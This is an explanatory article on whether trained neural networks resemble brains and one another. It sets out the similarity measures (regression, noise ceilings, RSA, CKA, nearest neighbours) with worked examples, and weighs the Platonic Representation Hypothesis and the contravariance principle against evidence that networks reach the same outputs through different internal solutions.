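# Do trained neural networks work like brains? The evidence for convergence and for different routes to the same competence

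## What counts as brain-like, and how likeness is measured

An artificial neural network is a computer program built from many simple calculating elements joined by adjustable connections, an arrangement its inventors borrowed loosely from the nervous system. It learns to recognise a face or continue a sentence from examples rather than from rules that someone wrote down. Brains also get much of their skill from experience. Neuroscientists now routinely compare the two by presenting the same photographs, sounds or sentences to a network and to an animal or a person, recording what happens inside each, and checking how well one record predicts the other. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues recount in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) that such comparisons multiplied after networks trained on a visual task predicted activity in the visual cortex better than models designed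 by hand. Studies of hearing and language followed.

Researchers dispute what the resemblance means. Some think a demanding task has so few good solutions that evolution and training arrive at the same one. Others think the solutions differ and overlap only in features that current instruments and statistics can detect. The dispute has some practical importance because people base many of their expectations about artificial intelligence on what they know of other people. For example, they form expectations this way about which mistakes it will make and whether it will pick up human values from human text. Some of those expectations hold only if networks and brains solve problems in similar ways.

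### Networks, layers and training

A neural network is made of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function, often one that replaces negative totals with zero. With that function, inputs of 2 and 3 and weights of 0.5 and −0.2 give a total of 0.4 and an output of 0.4. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be −0.5 and the output would be 0. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of each pixel, each later layer receives the outputs of the layer before it, and the last layer gives the answer, such as a probability for "dog".

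Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. The network receives an image and produces an answer, and a formula scores how wrong the answer is. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and the training program moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many repetitions, the answers are mostly right. Nothing in this procedure refers to a brain, so any resemblance that appears afterwards needs an explanation. Adversarially trained networks will come up again. They learn from images that a program has altered slightly to cause wrong answers, with the correct labels kept, until their answers hold steady under such alterations.

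To study a network's internal activity, a researcher shows it an image and records the output of every unit in a layer as a list of numbers. Repeating this for a set of images produces a table with one row per image and one column per unit, which is how *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines a layer's representation. A brain area yields the same kind of table, with recorded neurons or small patches of tissue as its columns. Each row can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per column. The more similar the activity two images evoke, the closer together their points lie.

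### The ventral stream and two ways of recording from it

Most of the evidence on vision comes from the ventral stream, a chain of areas in the primate cortex that runs from V1 through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A separate pathway, the dorsal stream, handles motion. According to *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model*, neurons in V1 respond to edges of a particular orientation, some neurons in V4 are tuned to the curvature of an object's outline, and neurons in later regions combine information from larger parts of the image to respond selectively to complex shapes. Activity at the end of the chain depends on what the object is and tolerates changes in its position, size, pose and background. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* treats that tolerance as the key to what it calls core object recognition, the ability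 of humans and macaques to identify objects accurately from a glimpse of under 100 milliseconds. This progression from simple features to whole objects resembles a layered network, so researchers began comparing the two early on.

Electrodes record the electrical activity of neurons directly and with fine timing, but they reach only a small sample of cells. Because they require surgery, the recordings used to study the ventral stream come mostly from macaques. Much of the timing detail goes unused when networks are compared with brains. Brain-Score, a public benchmark that ranks networks by their likeness to the brain, has a main neural test that averages each recording site's response to an image into one number, over a window from 70 to 170 milliseconds, according to *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019).

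Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) is the usual choice for human volunteers because it needs no surgery and covers the whole brain. It detects neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active tissue draws in oxygenated blood, whose magnetic properties differ from those of deoxygenated blood, and the scanner picks up the difference. This change arrives seconds after the neural activity, as *Simultaneous EEG-fMRI* notes. The scanner also combines signals from many neurons within small blocks called voxels. *A comparison of fMRI adaptation and multivariate pattern classification analysis* gives 3 millimetres a side as a typical voxel size, whereas V1 neurons that prefer the same edge orientation cluster in columns about half a millimetre across, so one voxel mixes neurons with different preferences. A network that matches fMRI data has therefore matched a slow, blurred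 summary of neural activity, which doesn't show whether it also matches single neurons.

### Four things that can be alike

"Works like a brain" can refer to behaviour (the answers a system gives), representation (its pattern of activity at some stage), mechanism (the sequence of computations that turns input into output) or the learning rule (the procedure that changed its connections). In arithmetic, for example, two systems can easily match in one of these respects and differ in another.

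Ann and Ben both add 47 and 38 and get 85. Ann adds the units to get 15, adds the tens to get 70, then combines them. Ben rounds 47 up to 50, gets 88 and takes away 3. Their behaviour is the same, but they hold different numbers in mind along the way. Clara's working contains the same 15 and 70 as Ann's, but Ann remembers that 7 and 8 make 15, while Clara counts up from 7 on her fingers. They use the same representation but reach it by different mechanisms. Dev performs the same steps as Ann but learned them differently. Ann's teacher corrected each step, while Dev learned by trial and error and heard only whether the total was right.

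Correct answers to easy sums can't show whether Ann and Ben use different methods, but their mistakes might. If Ann forgets to carry the ten from her 15, she gets 75, and if Ben adds the 3 he should subtract, he gets 91. Similarly, much of the more telling evidence about networks and brains comes from errors or unusual inputs.

Klabunde and colleagues point out that when two networks give clearly different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final step alone accounts for the difference. But two networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations. A shared learning rule doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either, because the same rule applied to different experience can produce a different skill.

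How brain-like a network needs to be depends on its purpose. Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Only Brains Align with Brains* for separate standards for networks used as tools and networks used as computational models of the visual cortex. A tool may only need to predict neural activity well. A claim that the network computes as the cortex does needs stronger evidence. The four measures below all compare representations, and they cannot provide that evidence alone.

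### Linear predictivity and the noise ceiling

The most common way to compare a network with a brain is to predict one from the other. The researcher takes the activity of a network layer for some of the images and finds the weighted sum of units that best reproduces one neuron's responses. The weights then stay fixed, and the same sum has to predict the neuron's responses to images that played no part in the fitting. With y for the neuron's actual responses to those held-out images, ŷ for the predictions and ȳ for the average response, the share of variance explained is

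R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

A perfect prediction scores 1, and one no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Researchers score each neuron this way and report the median or mean. Forward predictivity measures how well network units predict neurons, and reverse predictivity measures how well neurons predict units. The two scores can differ widely. If a layer of 1,000 units contains ten that track the recorded neurons and 990 that do something no neuron does, the forward score may be excellent, because the regression can give the 990 a weight of zero. The mismatch shows up only in the reverse score, which is low because the neurons can't predict those 990 units.

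No model can reach 1 on real data, because a neuron's response to the same image varies from one showing to the next. The noise ceiling is the best score that the data allow. Maier and colleagues set out the standard case, in which the experimenter shows each image n times and averages the responses. If S is the variance that the images cause and N the variance of the noise on a single showing, the highest correlation any model can reach with the averaged data is

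ceiling = √( S / (S + N/n) )

For a neuron whose noise variance (N) is four times its signal variance (S), the ceiling is 0.45 with one showing and 0.89 with sixteen. S and N are unknown in practice, so researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well repeated responses agree. They split the repeats randomly into two halves, average each half, and calculate the correlation r between the two averages. They then estimate the ceiling as √(2r / (1 + r)), which corrects for each half having only half the data.

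Suppose the halves correlate at 0.6. The ceiling on explained variance is then 2r / (1 + r) = 0.75, and the ceiling on the correlation is its square root, 0.87. A network whose predictions correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.6 explains 0.36 of the variance, which is 48% of what is explainable. Dividing the correlation of 0.6 by 0.75 would wrongly give 80%. Maier and colleagues cite work by van Bree and colleagues showing that researchers often confuse the two ceilings. Published scores also use different scales. The 2019 Brain-Score paper reports the median correlation, while *Layerwise complexity-matched learning yields an improved model of cortical area V2* (2023) reports the median squared correlation divided by the squared ceiling, so readers need to know which scale a score uses to interpret it.

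Maier and colleagues found that the usual estimators set the ceiling too low when the repeats come from different people, or from sessions in which the same person responds somewhat differently. Dividing by a ceiling that is too low inflates every model's score. In such cases, they advise giving an interval from the raw score to the score divided by the estimated ceiling, capped at 1.

Höfling and colleagues adopt the NeuroAI Turing Test, a criterion that Feather and colleagues proposed in 2025. A model passes if its representation is as similar to a person's as other people's representations are. This seems fairer than requiring a perfect match, since people differ from one another. The test still needs a measure of similarity, though, and a lenient one makes it easier to pass.

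### Three measures that compare arrangements

Regression needs a fitted map from units to neurons. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, avoids the fitting. It starts from a table, for each system separately, of how different the activity is for every pair of stimuli. As *Representational geometry* explains, two such tables have the same rows and columns even when one comes from 500 units and the other from 80 neurons, so nobody has to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron. A frequent choice for the difference between the activity patterns of stimuli i and j is one minus their correlation:

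D(i, j) = 1 − corr(xᵢ, xⱼ)

RSA score = corr(entries of D for system X, entries of D for system Y)

Each pair of images counts once, so 100 images give 4,950 entries to correlate. Some researchers use straight-line distance in place of D, and some correlate the ranks of the entries instead of their values.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a close relative; the "alignment" in its name is a mathematical term for agreement and has nothing to do with AI alignment. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing networks. First subtract each unit's average, so that every column of the activity tables X and Y has a mean of zero. Then

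CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator equals what one gets by tabulating how similar each pair of stimuli is in X, doing the same for Y, multiplying the two tables entry by entry and adding up. The denominator keeps the result between 0 and 1.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score discards most of this detail. For each stimulus i, list the k stimuli closest to it in X, call that set N_X(i), and do the same in Y. The score is the average share of the two lists that coincides:

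score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used the nearest-neighbour measure with k = 10 on sets of about a thousand items. They had first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They justified the change by arguing that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter much. The choice is defensible, but it narrows the claim, because a high score shows agreement only about close neighbours, not about the overall layout.

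Each measure is unaffected by certain changes in a representation. "Rotation" in the table means remixing the units without changing any of the distances between stimuli.

| Measure | Changes that leave the score as it was | Changes that can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear predictivity, network to brain | Any reversible linear remixing of the network's units, including stretching; surplus units, apart from their effect on the fitting | Loss of a signal the neurons carry; nonlinear distortion |
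| RSA with straight-line distances | Reordering units, rotation, a constant shift, uniform scaling; with ranks, also any distortion that keeps the order of the distances | Stretching some directions more than others |
| CKA (linear) | Reordering units, rotation, a constant shift, uniform scaling | Stretching some directions more than others |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Anything that keeps each item's set of k neighbours, including changes of order within the set | Replacing a close neighbour with another item |

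Researchers disagree about which differences a measure should ignore. Raghu and colleagues argued that it should ignore any reversible linear remixing of a layer's activity, because the next layer could undo the remixing and the network would behave as before. Kornblith and colleagues proved that if a measure ignores all such remixings, and both layers have at least as many independent directions of activity as there are stimuli, every comparison gives the same score, however different the layers are. They added that networks trained from different random starts have large activity in the same directions, so a measure that ignores size misses something the networks share. The theorem also explains why regression needs to be tested on held-out images. When there are more units than images, regression can fit the images already seen perfectly even if the fit shows no real likeness. Some critics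 consider regression too flexible even with that precaution.

### Four stimuli, two verdicts

A small case shows how far the measures can part company. Take two layers, A and B, of one unit each, so that every stimulus is a point on a line. Layer A gives dog 0, cat 1, horse 3 and cup 20. Layer B gives dog 0, horse 1, cat 3 and cup 20. Cat and horse have traded places and nothing else has changed. The distances are:

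| Pair | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 3 |
| dog–horse | 3 | 1 |
| cat–horse | 2 | 2 |
| dog–cup | 20 | 20 |
| cat–cup | 19 | 17 |
| horse–cup | 17 | 19 |

RSA correlates the two columns and gives 0.98, which is close to perfect. CKA gives 0.97. But comparing nearest neighbours with k = 1 gives a score of 0, because no item has the same nearest neighbour in both layers. Between layer A and layer B, the dog's nearest neighbour changes from the cat to the horse, the cat's from the dog to the horse, the horse's from the cat to the dog, and the cup's from the horse to the cat.

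The high figures come from the cup, which is so far from the animals in both layers that its three distances account for nearly all the variation in each column. Correlating ranks reduces this effect and gives 0.71. Without the cup, the RSA score drops to −1, because the two layers rank the three remaining distances in opposite orders. The nearest-neighbour score is just as sensitive to the choice of k. It rises from 0 to 1 at k = 2, since each item's two nearest neighbours are the same in both layers. At k = 3 it is 1 for any pair of layers, because every other item counts as a neighbour. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes the same drift towards 1 on large datasets as k approaches the size of the set. Even unrelated representations share some neighbours, on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of them, according to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026).

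The nearest-neighbour score can also be high when the RSA score is low. For example, six stimuli might lie in tight pairs along a line in one layer, with dog and cat at 0 and 1, cup and mug at 5 and 6, and oak and elm at 100 and 101. In a second layer, the crockery and the trees swap places. Every item keeps its nearest neighbour, so the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is a perfect 1. The RSA score is about −0.09, because the animals are closer to the crockery in the first layer and closer to the trees in the second.

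## Theoretical arguments for one solution and for many

Training adjusts a network until its answers are good. Whether good answers require a particular internal process is partly a mathematical question, and researchers have proved theorems that seem to support both views. The theorems are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how much spare capacity a network has, what disturbances it must withstand and how it is trained. Much of the disagreement is about which assumptions fit real networks and brains.

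### Three reasons to expect convergence

Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that, as networks grow more capable, those trained on photographs and those trained on sentences will arrive at the same statistical model of the world behind both. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows.

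Huh and colleagues argue that every additional task rules out some representations. A network that only has to distinguish daytime photographs from night-time ones can use average brightness. If it also has to name animals and judge distances, brightness is not enough, and fewer representations work for all three tasks. They point out that predicting the next word of a text amounts to a diverse set of tasks, so training a language model rules out many representations. They limit the argument to general-purpose systems, since a network built only to predict protein structures may do best with shortcuts that are useless elsewhere.

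Larger networks should also be more likely to converge on the same representation. Two small networks may both be unable to compute the best representation and end up with different approximations of it, while two large ones can both compute it. This assumes that a single best representation exists. If several are equally good, a larger network can compute more of them, so size may not lead to convergence.

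Huh and colleagues answer that worry by appealing to simplicity. Among the solutions that fit the same data, training tends to find simple ones, and they suggest that this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Engineers encourage it with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but some of it appears without any penalty. For the argument to cover brains, though, the same solutions would have to be simple for both brains and networks. Brains are under pressure to save energy and keep their wiring short, and it isn't obvious that these pressures favour the same solutions as weight decay.

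### What an idealized learner recovers

Huh and colleagues also prove a convergence result for an imaginary world made of separate events. Each event produces exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, and either is enough to identify the event. A "contrastive" learner receives pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. It turns each observation into a list of numbers, f, and scores a pair by multiplying matching entries and adding up (the dot product). With enough data and capacity, the best possible scores are

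f(a) · f(b) = log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) P(b) ) ] + c

where P(a, b) is how often a and b occur close together, P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information of a and b. If gulls appear in 10% of moments and waves in 20%, chance alone would bring them together in 2%. If they actually coincide in 6%, their pointwise mutual information is log 3, or about 1.1. It is zero for unrelated events and negative for events that avoid each other.

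Since each event has one picture and one sentence, the sentences about gulls and waves occur together exactly as often as the pictures do. A learner trained on pictures and another trained on sentences therefore learn the same table of dot products. These dot products determine every distance, because the squared distance between a and b is f(a)·f(a) + f(b)·f(b) − 2f(a)·f(b), and a constant added to every dot product cancels out.

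Real data violate the one-to-one assumption. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys, and *Back into Plato's Cave* stresses that one caption can fit many images and one image can fit many captions. For such cases, Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version, in which the information that two kinds of data share limits how similar their representations can become. Comparisons with a brain face another problem. The formula describes how often things occur together in the learner's data, and these frequencies differ between web photographs and what an infant sees, even though both sample the same world.

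Philosophers have objected to the word "reality" in the hypothesis. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, which is that correlations don't settle what a representation is about. If a unit responds to horses and also to cows at dusk, it might stand for horses and sometimes be wrong, or stand for "horse or cow at dusk" and always be right. These objections don't affect the derivation, which concerns only dot products, but they count against reading it as proof that networks represent the same reality.

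### Harder tasks, fewer mechanisms

In neuroscience, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a principle closely related to the argument from many tasks. Their contravariance principle holds that the set of solutions shrinks as the task gets harder. They use it to explain why networks trained only to recognise objects come to resemble the visual cortex: the task is so demanding that few solutions were available to either evolution or training. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) conclude that neuroscientists should compare brains and networks on difficult, natural tasks, because simplified tasks allow solutions that no brain uses.

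The core of the principle is hard to dispute. If every solution to task A also solves task B, A can't have more solutions than B. But fewer solutions aren't necessarily more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie at −100, −1, 1 and 100 on some scale, and a harder task eliminates the middle two. The remaining solutions, −100 and 100, are the two that were farthest apart.

Philosophy of mind offers one reason to expect many solutions. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to a particular brain state, because an octopus presumably feels pain too, with a very different nervous system. The idea that one mental state or function can have many physical bases is called multiple realizability. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, cite comparable cases from biology, where detailed models of neurons and small circuits behave almost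 identically despite considerable differences in their make-up.

Multiple realizability is a claim about what is possible, so it can't show that evolution or training would ever produce alternative mechanisms. Whether it applies also depends on how finely one describes the function. Ann and Ben, who add 47 and 38 by different methods, perform the same function if only the total matters, but not if their typical mistakes matter too.

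### Same output, different distances

A very small network shows how much freedom correct answers can leave. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it omits the step that replaces negative totals with zero. Each layer is then a plain grid of weights, written here with a semicolon between rows:

W₁ = [1 0; 1 1]  W₂ = [2 1]

Let the inputs be (1, 0) for a dog, (1, 1) for a cat and (3, −2) for a cup. The hidden activity is (1, 1) for the dog, (1, 2) for the cat and (3, 1) for the cup, and the outputs are 3, 4 and 7.

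Now insert a matrix Q after the first layer and its inverse before the second. Q = [1 0; 0 4] quadruples the activity of the second hidden unit, and Q⁻¹ = [1 0; 0 ¼] undoes the change. Absorbing them into the layers gives a new network:

QW₁ = [1 0; 4 4]  W₂Q⁻¹ = [2 ¼]

Multiplying the two layers together gives [3 1] in both networks, so they agree on every possible input, including ones that neither has met. Their hidden distances differ:

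| Pair | Original network | Altered network |
|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 4 |
| dog–cup | 2 | 2 |
| cat–cup | 2.24 | 4.47 |

The dog's nearest neighbour is the cat in the original network and the cup in the altered one. RSA with these distances gives −0.16, yet linear regression would predict either hidden layer perfectly from the other. Any invertible matrix could replace Q, so infinitely many networks compute this function. A rotation would preserve the distances in the hidden layer, but most invertible matrices would change them.

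Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every optimal solution of two-layer linear networks, whatever the training data. In one task, the network learns where items belong in a hierarchy. They found weights that produce correct answers even though the hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant. The distances between these points carry no information about the hierarchy.

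High similarity can also mislead. When Braun and colleagues compared networks that computed different functions, linear predictivity depended mainly on the type of solution and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function. A hidden layer that encodes a lot of irrelevant detail about the inputs predicts other hidden layers well, whatever its network computes.

Real representations often reflect the task, which needs explaining given how much freedom networks have. Braun and colleagues show that the choice of representation narrows when a network must tolerate random disturbances of its weights. Doing well on new inputs or tolerating noisy inputs doesn't narrow it, because both depend only on the product of the two layers. With suitably scaled weight noise, the extra error grows with the sum of the squared hidden activities and the squared output weights. For the three inputs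 above, this sum is 22 in the original network and about 111 in the altered one. The lowest possible sum is about 17.2, and every network that reaches it places dog, cat and cup along a line with gaps in the ratio 1 to 3, like the outputs 3, 4 and 7. At this minimum, the task fixes the representation, apart from rotations and reflections.

Synapses fluctuate, so brains may well face this pressure, and weight decay pushes networks in a similar direction. Braun and colleagues still treat it as a bias that some systems have rather than a general law. They also point to representational drift, seen in several species and brain regions, in which the neural response to a stimulus changes over time while behaviour apparently stays the same. Drift is consistent with a brain moving among equivalent solutions, although it could also be a rotation that preserves the distances between responses.

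### What nonlinear units rule out

Q can be inserted freely because the small network is linear. In most networks, units replace negative totals with zero, so each unit's response bends where its total crosses zero. Yamins and Nayebi use these bends to prove that if two networks match up to a linear map at two neighbouring layers, their units match one to one, apart from scaling. A reversible linear map can't create or remove a bend, so every bend that affects the next layer in one network must coincide with a bend in the other. If the task requires at least m of a layer's d units, at least m/d of the units have an exact partner. A task that needed 600 units in a layer of 768 would guarantee a match for 78% of them.

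A further theorem, unlike the earlier one, does not require the networks to match already at neighbouring layers. If their last layers match up to a linear map, then so does each earlier layer in turn, except for a set of weights that a random choice would almost never hit. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for "minimal" solutions to sufficiently hard tasks.

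Minimal means, roughly, that no unit duplicates the work of others. This condition matters because copying a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies leaves a nonlinear network's output unchanged, as does adding a unit whose outgoing weights are zero. Braun and colleagues used changes like these to alter the similarities in a network's hidden layer at will. They also took a network with 1,024 hidden units that recognised handwritten digits and reshaped its hidden activity into a picture of two elephants without changing the label it gave any training image.

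Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that no one has yet tested whether real systems are minimal or whether training avoids the exceptional weights. They argue that the units added to large models must be useful because the models keep improving with size, and they speculate that the need to save energy limits redundancy in brains. However, improvement with size shows only that the added units are useful on average, while minimality requires that none be redundant.

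Matching at the last layer is also a demanding condition, because a network and a monkey can agree on most labels and still differ in their errors. A version of the theorem allows for such differences, but its error bound is multiplied by some factor at each step back from the last layer. If each step doubled the error, ten steps would multiply the squared error by about a million, and the guarantee would be useless unless the mismatch at the last layer was tiny. Yamins and Nayebi haven't yet calculated the actual factors.

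### Two networks that draw the same skull

The elephants had to be constructed deliberately. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) instead compares networks that reached the same output through two real search processes. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and returning a colour for that pixel. Recording a hidden unit's activity at every pixel produces a picture of what that unit does, so every hidden unit can be inspected.

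One network came from Picbreeder, a project in which people chose images they liked and a program mutated and recombined the networks that generated them. Over many generations, this produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote that network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes, and trained another network by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The outputs match, but the hidden units look very different. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured" because it splits information about one concept into disconnected pieces, and "entangled" because features that should be independent affect one another. The evolved network comes closer to the opposite, which they call a unified factored representation.

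Other networks from the project show the same contrast. In the gradient-trained version of a butterfly network described in *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), the units have asymmetric, fine-grained patterns that don't follow the insect's structure. Small weight changes also affect the two kinds of network differently. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that these changes tend to break up the image in the gradient-trained networks, and that gradient descent finds well-organised solutions only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeated the breeding with AI models choosing the images. The resulting skull changed fairly smoothly when its weights changed, but no single weight neatly opened the mouth or closed an eye. The difference seems to matter for later learning, since *Unified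 Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that the unified networks better retain what they have already learned.

These pairs are good evidence that search history can shape a mechanism even when the output is fixed. They are weaker evidence against contravariance, because its defenders can reply that drawing one picture is an easy task that many mechanisms can do. The comparison also doesn't separate several possible causes, including human choice, a structure that grew during the search and the absence of a fixed goal. Kumar and colleagues suspect that any method aimed at a single fixed objective, not just gradient descent, tends to produce fractured representations. They extend this idea to large models only as a hypothesis.

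### Which similarities training settles

Two representations can agree in some respects and differ in others, so whether they converge may depend on which kind of agreement is meant. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the kinds by strength. Networks that agree on all distances must also agree on relative distances, on the order of the distances from shortest to longest, and on each item's nearest neighbours. Agreement on neighbours guarantees none of the stronger kinds. Huh and colleagues describe idealized learners that agree on all distances, but in their experiments they measured agreement on nearest neighbours.

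Shi and colleagues then prove, for two simple systems, which kinds of agreement separate training runs reach. One is a linear autoencoder, a two-layer linear network that learns to reproduce its input. With a single hidden unit, whose incoming weight is e and outgoing weight is w, the network succeeds whenever ew = 1. Training in very small steps never changes e² − w². If both weights start positive, a run where this difference is 0 therefore ends at e = w = 1, and a run where it is 1.5 ends at e = 1.41 and w = 0.71. With several hidden units, the random starting weights stretch different directions by different amounts, much as Q did above. Two runs then end with different relative distances, and more data can't correct this. Weight decay can, because balanced weights have the smallest penalty.

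Their simulations support this. Without weight decay, none of 48 pairs of runs met the criteria for neighbours, relative distances or CKA at any finite sample size, but with weight decay, runs agreed reliably from 4,096 training examples upwards.

The other system is a contrastive learner in a small artificial world, trained with either of two standard objectives. As the data grow, both objectives lead to the same order of distances but to different lengths. Where one gives a squared distance D, the other gives

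2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

where e is now the base of natural logarithms and t is a constant of the artificial world. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73. Nearest neighbours survive this squeezing of the longer distances, but CKA stays below 1. The exact agreement that Huh and colleagues derived thus depends on the learners having the same kind of objective, even in an ideal world.

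Networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions differed from each other in less orderly ways. After training on 500,000 small pictures, all 64 pairs of networks with different objectives disagreed even about which pictures were neighbours. In the theorem, allowing for any distortion that preserves the order of distances removes all the mismatch left by a straight-line fit, but in these networks it removed only about 15%. The proofs identify the objective and the training procedure, along with the data, as things that affect convergence, but they don't account for most of the difference between these networks. The proofs are even harder to apply to a brain, because nobody knows its objective or its learning rule with certainty.

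### A shared world, a shared task or copied data

When a network resembles a brain, the cause of the resemblance matters as well as its degree. Both systems may have learned the structure of the same world, as Huh and colleagues propose, even if they learned it for different purposes. Both may have solved the same task, as in the contravariance principle, and Yamins and Nayebi expect this to produce a closer resemblance than a shared world alone. Or the network may have acquired the resemblance from human-made training data, such as the text used to train language models or the labels used to train many image classifiers.

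Only a shared world and a shared task produce convergence under optimization pressure. In those cases, the problem pushes two independent searches towards similar solutions, so the similarity is evidence that there are few good alternatives. A network that copies people is also optimized, but it is optimized to match them, so it would learn to classify things as they do even if many other schemes worked equally well. Its classifications would also have been different if people's had been, unlike those of a network that had converged.

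The causes are hard to separate. Huh and colleagues report that language models arrange colours roughly as human perception does, and that a similar arrangement emerges from how often colours occur together in photographs. The photograph result suggests that the similarity comes from a shared world. But people with human colour vision wrote the text, and engineers designed cameras and image formats to suit that vision, so copying from humans could explain part of both results. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers often set out to build systems that reason like people. This bias could make AI systems look more human even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

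If networks and brains converge because they share a world or task, their resemblance should persist in networks that learn without human text or labels, provided they face the same demands. If the resemblance instead comes from copying, it should fade wherever human data contain little for the network to imitate.

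## Comparing trained networks with each other

Networks are much easier to compare with each other than with brains. A researcher can record every unit of a network without noise, for as many inputs as computing time allows. If a shared world or task pushes separate learners towards one solution, networks with different training should turn out similar.

### The 2024 experiments

Some of the older evidence comes from "stitching", in which a researcher cuts two trained networks partway through and joins the front of one to the back of the other with a simple trained layer. If the hybrid still works, the back half can use the front half's output. Huh and colleagues report that Lenc and Vedaldi did this in 2015 with two networks, one trained to recognise objects and the other scenes. The hybrids performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than later ones.

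Huh and colleagues ran two comparisons of their own. In one, they tested 78 vision networks on 19 image-classification tasks and grouped them by how many tasks each solved, counting a task as solved if the network reached 80% of the best result in the collection. They then measured the mutual nearest-neighbour score (k = 10) within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. The score was higher in groups whose networks solved more tasks.

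The result is hard to interpret because 60 of the 78 networks had one of two standard designs and differed mainly in their training images, many of which were synthetic. A network trained only on synthetic images will probably do badly on the tests and also represent photographs oddly, so part of the trend may come from the training images rather than from ability.

The other comparison used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Vision networks processed the images and language models processed the captions, so each item had one set of neighbours among the images and another among the captions. The vision networks included DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels or captions, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. For each pair of networks, Huh and colleagues compared every layer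 of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. They averaged a language model's activity over the words of a caption because its activity at the last word gave no strong signal.

The better a language model predicted web text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP scored highest, as expected for a network trained on captions, but its score fell after further training on labelled photographs. More detailed captions raised the scores.

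Even so, the highest score was only 0.16, which means that an item's ten nearest neighbours among the images and its ten nearest among the captions had 1.6 items in common on average. This is well above chance, since unrelated representations would share about 0.1 items, for a score of 0.0098 (10/1,023), but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a major difference that still needs explaining.

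### Why larger networks look more alike by chance

Gröger and colleagues showed that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger language models usually perform better, so this effect alone could make better models appear to converge.

One cause is the width of a layer, meaning its number of units. Take two layers whose units respond to n stimuli at random. Any two columns of random numbers will correlate slightly by accident, and the squared correlation averages 1/(n − 1). Layers with d₁ and d₂ units have d₁ × d₂ such pairs of columns, so the accidental agreement adds up to

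d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

CKA divides this total by a measure of each layer's similarity to itself. When a layer has far fewer units than the number of stimuli, n, that measure grows only with the square root of the layer's width. If both layers have d units, the chance score is therefore about d/n. For wider layers of independent, equally active units, a closer approximation is d/(n + d). With 1,024 stimuli, layers of 100 units would score 0.09 by chance, layers of 1,024 units 0.5, and layers of 8,192 units 0.89. Chance scores are lower in real layers, whose units tend to rise and fall together, but they still grow with the number of independent directions in which the activity varies. The chance level of the nearest-neighbour score doesn't depend on width.

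Depth adds to the inflation when the reported score is the highest across all pairs of layers. Two 32-layer networks have 1,024 such pairs between them, and the highest of 1,024 chance scores will usually be well above the average. In simulations with pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA score kept rising as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

They corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that each image was paired with a random caption, and repeating the whole analysis. They applied the same shuffle to every layer and again kept the highest score. Many shuffles show what scores the procedure produces when there is no true correspondence. If s is the score for the correct pairs and τ is a threshold that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, then

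corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A perfect match still scores 1.

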